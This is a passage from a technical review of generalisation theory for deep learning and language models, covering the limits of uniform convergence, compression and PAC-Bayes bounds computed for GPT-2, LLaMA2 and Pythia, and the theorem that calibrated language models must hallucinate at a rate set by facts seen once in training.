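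Restricting the class to functions that gradient descent can reach doesn't avoid this problem because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, gradient descent did reach functions that fit random labels. But it reached them only when the labels were random, and on real data it might stay within a much smaller set of functions. Theorists spent the following years looking for bounds that exploited this possibility.

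### Why a smaller class does not help

Most of the newer bounds measured the size of a network's weights or how far they had moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds could get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on the MNIST handwritten digits with a batch size of one. As the number of training examples, n, increased, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while two prominent bounds grew at least as fast as n^(0.68). The problem was less severe with larger batches. The blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* cites a comparison by Jiang and colleagues in which many of the complexity measures behind published bounds were negatively correlated with the generalisation gap, so they would often have ranked networks in the wrong order.

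Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which no bound of this type can work. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts. One is a signal, 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other is a noise vector z of D random Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D each, where D is much larger than n. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each training example. Its weights for the two parts end up as

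w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σ yᵢzᵢ

On a new input, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the classifier's output. The noise contributes almost nothing, because independent random vectors in very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the sign of the output is nearly always right. On training example i, w₂ contains a copy of that example's noise, which adds about 32yᵢ. The output is then about 36yᵢ, which also has the right sign.

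Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels the same, makes the classifier wrong on every example, because the signal still contributes 4yᵢ but the noise now contributes about −32yᵢ. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this reversed dataset was just as likely as the original.

To get the tightest possible uniform convergence bound, Nagarajan and Kolter restrict the class to the classifiers that gradient descent returns for this distribution, all of which have a risk of at most some small ε. The bound may fail on a fraction δ of possible datasets, but on the rest it must hold for every classifier in the class. If δ is at most 1/4, the excluded datasets and their reversed partners make up at most half of the total, so the bound must hold on both some dataset S and its reversed partner S′. The classifier trained on S has a risk of at most ε and an error of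 1 on S′, so a two-sided bound must be at least 1 − ε, even though the actual gap between the classifier's risk and its training error is at most ε.

Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar failure in a real two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every new point. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities near the training points. These irregularities rarely affect new inputs, but they make a two-sided bound useless.

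### How far the result reaches

The construction is consistent with the theorem that a class is learnable only if it has uniform convergence. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, learnability requires success on every distribution, whereas the puzzle about deep learning concerns a particular algorithm on a particular distribution.

A more serious limitation is that the bound fails because the classifier does worse on S′ than on the population, while a developer worries about the opposite. A one-sided bound on the restricted class would be at most ε, because every classifier in it has a risk of at most ε. But nobody could restrict the class this way without already knowing that the classifiers generalise. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply to purely one-sided bounds, but argue that existing techniques are hard to make one-sided.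 They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern a probability distribution over models and are usually one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

The theorem also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this caveat. The gap matters because many developers use weight decay. But the networks in the random-label experiment generalised without it, so a theory that required it would not explain those cases.

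Another reply is to apply uniform convergence to something other than the trained model. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* describes two later papers that avoid the problem by introducing an auxiliary class of functions. In the linear example, an obvious candidate is the same classifier with w₂ set to zero, which has few weights and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this and objected that it does not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. Their objection is fair, but in this case the rest of the explanation is that w₂ does little harm because new noise is nearly perpendicular to it. The example rules out an explanation by two-sided uniform convergence alone. It remains a conjecture that the same holds for image classifiers or language models.

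### Wilson's case that nothing here is mysterious

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not explain these results, but argues that much simpler models behave the same way and that a decades-old theorem applies to all of them.

Wilson gives the example of a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. When the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, because higher powers are penalised more. The same model can also use the higher powers to fit pure noise exactly. The class is flexible enough to make a class-wide bound useless, yet the polynomial generalises well on simple data. Wilson calls this preference for lower powers a *soft inductive bias*, since it favours some functions without excluding any. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that is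 not a neural network, also reproduces the experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. These examples show that the behaviour is not unique to deep networks.

The old theorem changes one step in the finite-class derivation. Instead of giving every function an equal share of the failure probability δ, it gives function h a share P(h)δ. The weights P(h) must add up to at most 1, and the theorist must choose them before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of every h is then at most

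√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Equal weights of 1/|H| give back the earlier bound. A function that takes k bits to describe in a suitable code can instead have a weight of 2^(−k), so ln(1/P(h)) is 0.693k. With 50,000 examples, the bound for a network with a 10,000-bit description is 0.26, however many parameters it has. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits for the labels alone, so its bound is 1.07. The weighted bound can therefore distinguish these two cases, which VC dimension cannot. Wilson cites a computed bound of 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

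The argument that deep learning is not mysterious is less complete, because the bound takes the compressed size of the trained network as an input, and the theorem does not explain why training produces compressible networks. Wilson concedes that it is an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly. He also lists features of deep networks that are distinctive or still poorly understood: they learn their own representations of the inputs, language models can pick up a wide range of tasks from examples in a prompt, and separately trained networks can often be joined by a path of parameter settings along which the training loss stays near zero.

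Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation. The weighted bound does not provide one, because it holds for any weights chosen in advance, including weights that favour the most convoluted functions. The guarantee holds because only a few functions can have large weights. Simplicity also depends on the choice of code, since a function that is short in one code may be long in another. Wilson answers that translating between programming languages adds at most a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. But a few kilobytes matter for CIFAR-10, where one kilobyte of description already puts the bound at about 0.24.

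### What the classical theorems still do well

The random-label experiment is consistent with the theorems, which give a useful guarantee only when the class is small. Large networks do not meet that condition. For a small class, the guarantee holds for any distribution and any training method. It also helps the shopper detect a poor choice of class. If no straight line separates good mangoes from bad ones, the training error will be high, and the shopper will know that the line is a bad rule.

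The most useful small class contains a single function. A finished network is fixed before anyone runs it on a test set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, whatever the network's size. With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the true error exceeds the test error by at most √(3.00/20,000) ≈ 0.012. If a developer uses those images to choose the best of 100 trained versions, the class has 100 members and the margin grows only to 0.019. A test set can therefore be reused many times before it becomes unreliable, provided that earlier results did not influence which versions were tested. The margin holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the test set.

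Even a bound based only on the number of parameters comes closer to being useful for a language model, because pretraining uses so many tokens. If the 300 billion training tokens of Pythia 160M were independent examples and the loss were the share of tokens the model gets wrong, the finite-class bound on the gap between training and test error would be about 0.08. But the tokens are not independent and the next-token loss has no upper limit, so the bound does not apply as it stands.

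## Guarantees computed for actual language models

The weighted union bound can be useful even for a very large network if the trained network compresses to few enough bits. Since 2023, researchers have used this idea to compute guarantees for language models, first for a small model that wrote ungrammatical text and later for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### From file size to guarantee

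A weight of 2^(−k) for each k-bit model is allowed only if all the weights add up to at most 1. They do if no model's string of bits is the beginning of another's. Someone who tosses a coin repeatedly, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, has a probability of 2^(−k) of starting with any given string of k bits, and the tosses can start with at most one model's string. For a loss with range Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h then satisfies

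R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √((k(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where k(h) is the length of its description in bits. This is a *description-length bound*. For the network with a 10,000-bit description and 50,000 examples, it again limits the gap to 0.26. An ordinary compressed file also needs a note of its own length, to show where it ends, but here that adds fewer than 30 bits. Anything the theorist fixes before seeing the data, such as the architecture or the seed of the random number generator, costs nothing.

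*PAC-Bayes bounds* extend this from single models to probability distributions over models. The theorist chooses a distribution P, the prior, before seeing the data, and training may then produce any distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

Here KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q, and it measures how far training has moved from the prior. If Q puts all its weight on one model h, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), which gives the description-length bound with a slightly larger final term.

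A spread-out Q can lower the bound. Suppose P gives equal weight to all 2^10,000 descriptions of 10,000 bits, and 2^4,000 of the models they describe fit the data about equally well. If Q is uniform over those models, KL is 6,000 ln 2, and the bound falls from 0.26 to 0.20. The bound is therefore lower when many settings of a network's parameters fit the data well, a kind of simplicity related to the learning coefficient of singular learning theory. However, the guarantee covers the average risk of models drawn from Q, not the risk of one fixed network. Dziugaite and Roy computed the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network this way in 2017, by training Q to make the bound small.

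### Documents as data points

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They had to handle dependent tokens, a loss with no upper limit, and far more parameters than the image classifiers had for which earlier bounds worked.

To get independent examples, "Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" treats each document as one data point and uses its average loss per token. To cap the loss, it mixes the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which is called prediction smoothing. With a 10% share for the guess and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least 0.1/50,000, so the loss per token is at most about 18.9 bits. Smoothing adds at most about 0.15 bits to the loss on any token, because it reduces the model's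 probabilities by at most a tenth.

Rounding and compressing a conventionally trained network of the GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, gave a bound of 70.76 bits per token. This bound is uninformative, because uniform guessing scores 15.62. Lotfi and colleagues therefore trained networks that were compressible from the start, using a method they call SubLoRA. The method starts from random parameters, which a short seed can reproduce. It restricts the change to each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices, whose entries are fixed random combinations of a much shorter list of numbers. Training adjusts only this list, so the seed and the list determine all 124 million parameters.

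The best SubLoRA model had a bound of 12.12 bits per token and a measured loss of 10.53 on held-out text. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 4.35. A loss of 10.53 bits corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 1,500, and 4.35 bits to about 1 in 20. The SubLoRA model often wrote ungrammatical text, so the guarantee covered a model too poor for practical use.

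The result still shows that a language model can learn something that carries over to new documents. Unlike VC dimension, the bound also depends on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the bound on the error in predicting the exact next token became vacuous.

Lotfi and colleagues also concluded that larger models are not merely better at regurgitating their training data, because four larger versions, with up to 849 million parameters, all had bounds below 12.12. The evidence for this is thin, since the lowest bound was 11.95, the bounds did not fall steadily with size, and bounds on classification error were better for smaller models. However, the researchers tuned only the smallest model thoroughly, so the larger ones might have had better bounds with equal tuning.

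### Tokens as data points

A text collection has far more tokens than documents, so a bound that counted tokens could allow a much longer description of the model. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) derived such a bound in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, without assuming that tokens are independent. For each token, they subtract the actual loss from the model's expected loss given the preceding text. These differences depend on one another, but each averages to zero given everything before it, like the winnings from each round of a fair game in which a gambler may change the stake between rounds. Their running total is a *martingale*. Azuma's inequality limits it in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent terms, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

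In the bound, n is now 9 billion for OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and 1.2 trillion for Amber, a larger collection. With this many data points, rounding the parameters of a finished model is enough. Lotfi and colleagues used versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with 2 bits per parameter. The table gives their token-level bounds in bits per token.

| Model | Compression | Bound | Uniform guessing |
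|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M | SubLoRA | 10.49 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 design, 124M | structured ("Monarch") weight matrices | 7.65 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124M | rounding after training | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 355M | rounding after training | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774M | rounding after training | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7B | 2 bits per parameter | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13B | 2 bits per parameter | 4.51 | 14.97 |
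| LLaMA2, 70B | 2 bits per parameter | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The quantised GPT-2 and LLaMA2 models write good text, a large improvement on the document-level result. But within each family the bounds rank the models in the wrong order. The larger model predicts text better but has the weaker guarantee, because its description is longer. If the loss has a range of 18 bits, the penalty with 1.2 trillion tokens is about 1.1 bits for the LLaMA2 model with 7 billion parameters and 3.6 bits for the one with 70 billion. Subtracting the penalty from the smaller model's bound would leave around 3 bits for the training loss, so the bound is fairly close to the model's measured performance.

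Counting tokens also limits the guarantee to contexts in the training text, because the theorem keeps those contexts fixed and redraws only the next token. Lotfi and colleagues answer that most contexts have many plausible continuations, so a model that had only memorised the continuations in its training text would do badly on redrawn tokens. This is a good reply to the objection about memorisation, but users mostly write new contexts. The theorem suits antibody design better, because biologists often start from a known sequence and change individual positions.

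They also report that an estimate of the quantity they bound has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks, although the bound itself gets worse as models get larger. The correlation comes from four GPT-2 models of increasing size, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate well with accuracy across them.

The guarantee for GPT-2 is much stronger than the one for a table of how often each token follows another, but only slightly stronger than the one for a GPT-2 model that can see only the last four tokens. The table had a bound of 10.5, about the same as the SubLoRA model. The four-token model had a bound of 7.9, and the model that could see 1,024 tokens had a bound of 7.6.

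### Compute-optimal training

The token-level bounds got worse as models grew, so they did not explain why larger models generalise so well. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem for models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that minimises loss for a fixed amount of computing.

Azuma's inequality allows for the possibility that the loss swings across its full range on every token. Actual losses vary much less, and an average of steadier numbers settles down faster. Finzi and colleagues proved an inequality that uses the measured variation, and from it derived the bound

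R ≤ R̂ + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

in which R is the risk of a compressed and smoothed copy and R̂ is the training loss of the original. V is the vocabulary size and Σ measures the variation in the loss. The complexity C is about (N/D) b ln 2, for N parameters of b bits each and D training tokens. The term √(2C) is the cost of smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the loss added by rounding.

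The loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. In the paper's example, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each parameter takes 3 bits, which makes C about 1/9. The term C ln V is then about 1.2 nats, whereas Azuma's inequality would give about 2.6. The whole gap is at most 1.8 nats, added to a training loss of around 2. Uniform guessing has a loss of about 11.

The measurements used checkpoints of the Pythia models, chosen to match the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and rounded to 4 bits. They excluded the 12-billion-parameter model because it did not quantise properly. Both the bound and the training loss fell as model size increased. But because the ratio of parameters to tokens and the number of bits were fixed, C was the same for every model, and the two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), add up to about 2 nats at every size. Only the variation and quantisation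 terms shrink, and together they amount to a fraction of a nat.

Finzi and colleagues argue that C itself falls with scale, based on an estimate of how much information training puts into a model. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits each token in a code based on the current network's predictions, and both then train on that token. At the end the receiver has the whole text and the trained model, and the total length of the transmission equals the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the length of the text when encoded with the finished model leaves the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which estimates the information in the model.

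For Pythia, this estimate grew only with the square root of the number of parameters, N, at about 600,000 × √N bits. For a model with a billion parameters, it is 19 billion bits, far more than the 4 billion bits of the rounded parameters. The estimate becomes smaller than the size of the rounded parameters only at 20 to 30 billion parameters, which is more than the largest Pythia model has.

The subtraction is also not a strict proof. It needs a lower limit on the size to which the text can be compressed with the help of the finished model, but the model's loss gives only an upper limit, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. "Provably" in the title is therefore too strong for the claim that complexity per token falls. Finzi and colleagues also concede that the argument takes the shape of the loss curve as given.

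Copies rounded to 4 bits should produce text nearly as good as the originals do. But the theorem covers a copy that is also smoothed, which means its predictions are mixed with a uniform guess over all tokens. When C is 1/9, the uniform guess makes up about 10% of the mixture, so about one in ten tokens sampled from that copy would be chosen uniformly at random. The smoothing is there for the proof, and nobody would deploy the smoothed model.

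### What the bounds cover

Each of these bounds limits the average next-token loss of one model, on text from the same distribution as the data. Rare failures barely change this average. If a smoothed model with a maximum loss of 19 bits is as wrong as possible on one token in 10,000, its average loss rises by at most 0.002 bits. This increase is hundreds of times smaller than the slack in the tightest bound above.

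The guarantee also does not cover the truth of a model's statements or the text it generates, since the model's own output soon creates contexts that no training text contained. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a bound on the quality of generated text might be more relevant than one on loss. The chat versions of LLaMA are more useful as assistants than the base models, but they had worse bounds because fine-tuning for dialogue made them worse at predicting web text.

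Even for average loss, a test set gives a stronger guarantee than compression bounds do. With 10,000 independent documents and a loss range of 19 bits, its margin is only 0.23 bits. Compression bounds are therefore mainly of interest as explanations of why the training loss carries over to new text.

### Do complexity measures explain generalisation?

If a complexity measure explains generalisation, it should rise and fall with the gap between training and test error. Jiang and colleagues compared complexity measures for image classifiers in 2019 and found none that did so for every kind of change in the training settings.

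Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for overparameterised networks, no bound can be close to the true risk in all cases. Suppose, in the oatmeal example, that a model is right about the six tasted bowls. A bound computed only from the model and those bowls has the same value whether the model is right or wrong about the two untasted kinds, but the risk is 0 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. To be valid, the bound must be at least 1/4, so it is loose whenever the model has generalised.

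This argument, like the no-free-lunch theorem, allows every possible labelling, so a bound could still be tight on the data people actually use. It also applies less directly to pretraining. Pythia 160M has about 5 billion bits of parameters at 32 bits each, while random labels for its 300 billion training tokens would take almost 5 trillion bits to store. The model could not have fitted such labels, so it is not overparameterised in the relevant sense.

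Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested whether generalisation measures stay stable under small changes that hardly affect a network's accuracy. One of the main measures they tested was the path norm, which measures the size of a network's weights along all paths from input to output. They trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on small pictures of clothing. With a standard form of gradient descent, the path norm was about 100,000 on small training sets and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam, another common optimiser, and the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold brought the path norm back above 100,000, although test error barely changed.

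The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training example. It fell slowly with the standard optimiser and rose by a factor of about 100 with Adam. In another test, Zhang and Louis replaced some of the labels with wrong ones, and a tenfold change in learning rate reversed the relation between the path norm and the amount of label noise. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it had nearly the same value for handwritten digits, clothing and the harder CIFAR-10 images, even though the test error showed obvious differences in difficulty.

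Zhang and Louis agree that the choice of optimiser affects generalisation, and that a good measure should respond to it, when the learned function changes. But they also prove that, in networks with normalisation layers, changing the learning-rate schedule can enormously increase the size of the weights while the function stays identical at every step, so a measure that grows in that case cannot be tracking generalisation.

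A bound based on the probability that random parameters produce a function that fits the training data did much better, and tracked both the amount of label noise and the difficulty of the dataset. But by construction it does not depend on the optimiser, and the approximation used to compute it leaves out feature learning, the changes in a network's internal representations during training. It therefore cannot explain improvements from either.

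Their criticism of compression bounds is most directly relevant to language models. In the tightest such bounds for image classifiers, the compressed network had a large training error, which rose towards its test error as they added data. The complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data, or between easy and hard datasets. These bounds were tight mainly because the compressed network was inaccurate. The SubLoRA result has the same weakness, since about 10.5 of its 12.12 bits come from the compressed model's poor predictions.

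The bounds for rounded models have a different limitation. They explain why a low training loss carries over to new tokens when tokens far outnumber parameters, but not why training reaches such a low loss. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, the complexity term depends only on the numbers of parameters and tokens, so training the same network on an equal amount of random text would change the bound only through the training loss.

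### Two theories from 2026

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, propose measuring a model's complexity by its internal activity instead of its parameters. They argue that language models should overfit because they have far more parameters than training tokens, but published counts contradict that premise. The open models in the earlier table had between about 200 and 1,870 training tokens per parameter. GPT-2 small, one of the two models they study, has 124 million parameters, and the public reconstruction of its training text has 9 billion tokens.

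One method uses the dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder learns for one layer of a network. It counts how many features the model uses across a sample of text and bounds the number of ways to choose that many features from the dictionary. The resulting bounds were 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small, where uniform guessing scores 15.62, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, where uniform guessing scores 17.97. Unlike SubLoRA, the method leaves the language model unchanged.

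The complexity penalty makes up nearly half of each bound, and it is unnecessary because the model and the autoencoder are both fixed before the 70,000 test sequences are drawn. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies directly, with a margin of less than 0.1 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that this would be tighter, but argue that it would treat the model as a black box, whereas their bound connects generalisation to sparse features.

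The numbers do not support that connection. GPT-2 used about 24,400 of the 24,576 features in its dictionary, and Gemma used about 16,000 of 16,384. The penalty formula, P ln(em/P) for P features out of m, gives a value close to m when nearly all the features are used, even though there are not many ways to choose the few features left out. Applying the formula to the omitted features instead would cut GPT-2's penalty from 7 bits to about 1.5. As computed, the penalty mostly reflects dictionary size, which the people who trained the autoencoder chose. Gemma's dictionary was smaller, so its lower penalty is not evidence that larger models have simpler representations.

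Litman and Guo (2026) make a more ambitious proposal in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*. They analyse training through the tangent kernel, a table of how much a gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. They divide the possible patterns of error on the training set into a "signal channel", along which training reduces the loss, and a "reservoir", along which it does not. They prove that errors in the reservoir do not affect predictions for new inputs.

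The proof is correct, but the result is less surprising than it first appears, because an error that never moved the parameters cannot have changed any prediction. The result also doesn't cover the most puzzling case, a network that interpolates noisy labels, because such a network has no training error left in the reservoir. For that case, the theory relies on directions in which training moves slowly and on a second argument about random batches.

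In the second argument, steps towards a real pattern point the same way from batch to batch, so their combined effect grows in proportion to training time. The combined effect of the random parts of the steps grows only with the square root of training time. Training 100 times as long therefore multiplies the first effect by 100 and the second by 10. This is a plausible reason why networks learn shared patterns faster than individual noisy labels. However, to show that the average pull of the noise is also small, Litman and Guo assume that swapping a few training examples barely changes the gradient along those directions. This is close to assuming that the network does not depend much on individual examples.

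The formula for predicting changes in test outputs from changes in training outputs is exact for squared loss, but it can leave a remainder for the next-token loss that language models use. It also requires the tangent kernel between training and test inputs over the whole run, so it can describe a completed run but cannot forecast one from the data and architecture alone.

The theory leads to a testable training rule, which is to update a parameter only when the average gradient in a batch is large relative to the disagreement between examples. For a batch of 65 examples whose gradients have a standard deviation of 1, the average must exceed 0.125. On a small arithmetic task, a network trained with the rule reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard optimiser. When Litman and Guo fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters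 on human preferences, 30% of which they had deliberately reversed, the rule raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1%. These results support the idea that agreement between examples helps to separate signal from noise, but they come from small experiments with scarce or noisy data and do not test the theory on large-scale pretraining.

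## A theorem that predicts a behaviour: why language models state falsehoods

The bounds on average loss do not limit how often a model states falsehoods. A *hallucination* is a fluent, plausible statement that is false, such as the citations of non-existent legal cases for which some lawyers were fined $5,000. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model which predicts text well must hallucinate at a certain minimum rate, even if its training text contains no errors. This minimum can be estimated by counting facts in the training text, which makes the prediction unusually specific for supervised learning theory.

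### Good prediction and false statements

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a model that writes new sentences of this kind will mostly write false ones, because what a particular person ate can't be inferred from other text. Kalai and Vempala call such facts *arbitrary*. The theorem does not apply to *systematic* facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from rules that a model can learn.

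The theorem concerns *calibrated* models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. To define calibration for a text generator, Kalai and Vempala group the statements it produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group is as common in real text as in the model's output. For example, if the model gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of one in a million, those statements must together make up one in a thousand statements in real text. The model can meet this condition without any information about which of the 1,000 are true.

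### Facts seen once

The theorem depends on how much real text consists of facts missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala estimate this with a method of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two people with short obituaries once each. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, are of birthdays that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate uses this share as the chance that the next mention will be of someone new. If the mentions are independent, the last of eleven is as likely as any other to be the only mention of a birthday. The chance that it is new therefore equals the expected share of one-off mentions among the eleven, which is close to the share among the first ten.

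Suppose a model trains on 100 million mentions of birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If the model gives the birthdays it has seen their true probabilities, these add up to about 80%. A calibrated model can't raise them to 100%, so the other 20% goes to people who never appeared in its training text. For these people it can only guess among 365 dates, and 364 guesses in 365 are wrong, so about 19.9% of its birthday statements are false.

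These errors are about people who do not appear in the training text. The one-off mentions only indicate how common such people are, and the model may have memorised all of those mentions correctly.

### From a generator to a classifier

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived this result from ordinary classification and extended it to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Write p for the distribution of the training text and q for the model's own distribution, so that q(E) is the probability that the model generates an error. Without prompts, the argument has four steps:

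1. Build a classification task. Half of its examples are statements drawn from p, with the label "valid". The other half are drawn uniformly from E, with the label "error".
2. Turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement x as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|. Let c be its misclassification rate on the task.
3. Consider the errors that it accepts. Each has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the task, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to q(E) as to c.
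4. Consider the valid statements that it rejects. Let B be the set of all statements for which q is at most 1/|E|. Real text falls in B with probability p(B), and the task halves this, so these mistakes add p(B)/2 to c. The model's output falls in B with a probability of at least p(B) − δ, where δ is the difference between q(B) and p(B). Valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output in B is false.

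Adding the last two steps gives

q(E) ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate in generation is thus at least about twice the error rate in classification. For example, a model might give all 365 dates equal probability of being one person's unknown birthday. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It correctly rejects every false date but also rejects the true one, so c is ½. Since δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

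No learning algorithm can do better than c = ½ on people it has never read about. If birthdays are random and unrelated to one another, the result is the same if the true date is drawn after training has finished, and the classifier cannot anticipate it. Twice the classification error is therefore at least about the share of missing facts, which the Good–Turing method estimates. For birthdays, with N training examples of which a share s are one-offs, the full theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%

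error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The second term has a 2 because "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer. With s = 0.2 and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 18.0% minus δ. With one million examples the figure is 7.7%, and with fewer than about 330,000 the bound is negative and so rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues summarise the example as an error rate of at least 20%, which is slightly too strong. They also describe a calibrated algorithm with an error rate of at most 20.1% on 100 million examples, so the minimum cannot be much higher than 20%.

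The general inequality also covers mistakes unrelated to missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it cannot use the "She" in "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the same sentence beginning with "He" is equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time. In classical terms, this is approximation error, while the unknown birthdays cause estimation error. Letter counting may be a similar case. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

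### Where the assumptions enter

| Assumption | Where it enters | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The training text contains no falsehoods | Step 4, where all real text in B is valid | Kalai and colleagues expect more errors, but do not prove it |
| Errors far outnumber valid statements | The term \|V\|/\|E\| | On true-or-false questions the term is 1, and the bound is vacuous |
| The model is calibrated at the threshold | The term δ | The minimum falls by δ |
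| Right answers are random and unrelated | The classification error of ½ on unseen facts | Patterns allow correct guesses, as with a person who eats the same lunch every day |
| Examples are independent, and prompts in use have the same distribution as in training | The Good–Turing estimate | The share of one-offs no longer indicates how often users ask about unseen facts |

Calibration is the most important assumption, and Kalai and colleagues derive it from the training loss. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor slightly different from 1, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The loss changes in proportion to the difference between how often the model generates such statements and how often they occur in real text. The size of this difference is δ. If δ is not zero, some small adjustment of this kind lowers the loss, so a model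 that is flexible enough to make the adjustment and has reached a minimum of the loss must have δ = 0. The derivation is correct, but it does not show how close a real training run comes to such a minimum.

A large δ removes the guarantee but doesn't indicate the actual error rate. A model that is certain of one wrong date has a δ of 1 and is always wrong. A model that always answers "I don't know" when the training text always gives a date also has a δ of 1, but it is never wrong.

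The original theorem needed the stronger assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely, on average, given the training data. Even then, its 99% version subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods. For birthdays, this means subtracting 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound vacuous in the 20% example. The theorem is better suited to facts like the tuna sandwich, which have far more possible falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the equal-probability assumption, the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough. For birthdays, this would happen after a few hundred documents.

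### Experiments on facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. The models then generated new records. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

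The direction matches the theorem, but the slope is only half what it would be for a calibrated model. This smaller slope is compatible with the theorem because the models became less calibrated as one-off facts became more common. Miao and Kearns used the theorem as a guide and did not check the inequality itself. The experiment therefore supports the link between rare facts and hallucination, but it does not support predicting the hallucination rate from the share of one-off facts alone.

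They then fine-tuned two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, all small by current standards, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer facts were one-offs. They also tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately making the models overconfident, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. For the smaller T5 model, with 27.65% one-off facts, this cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%.

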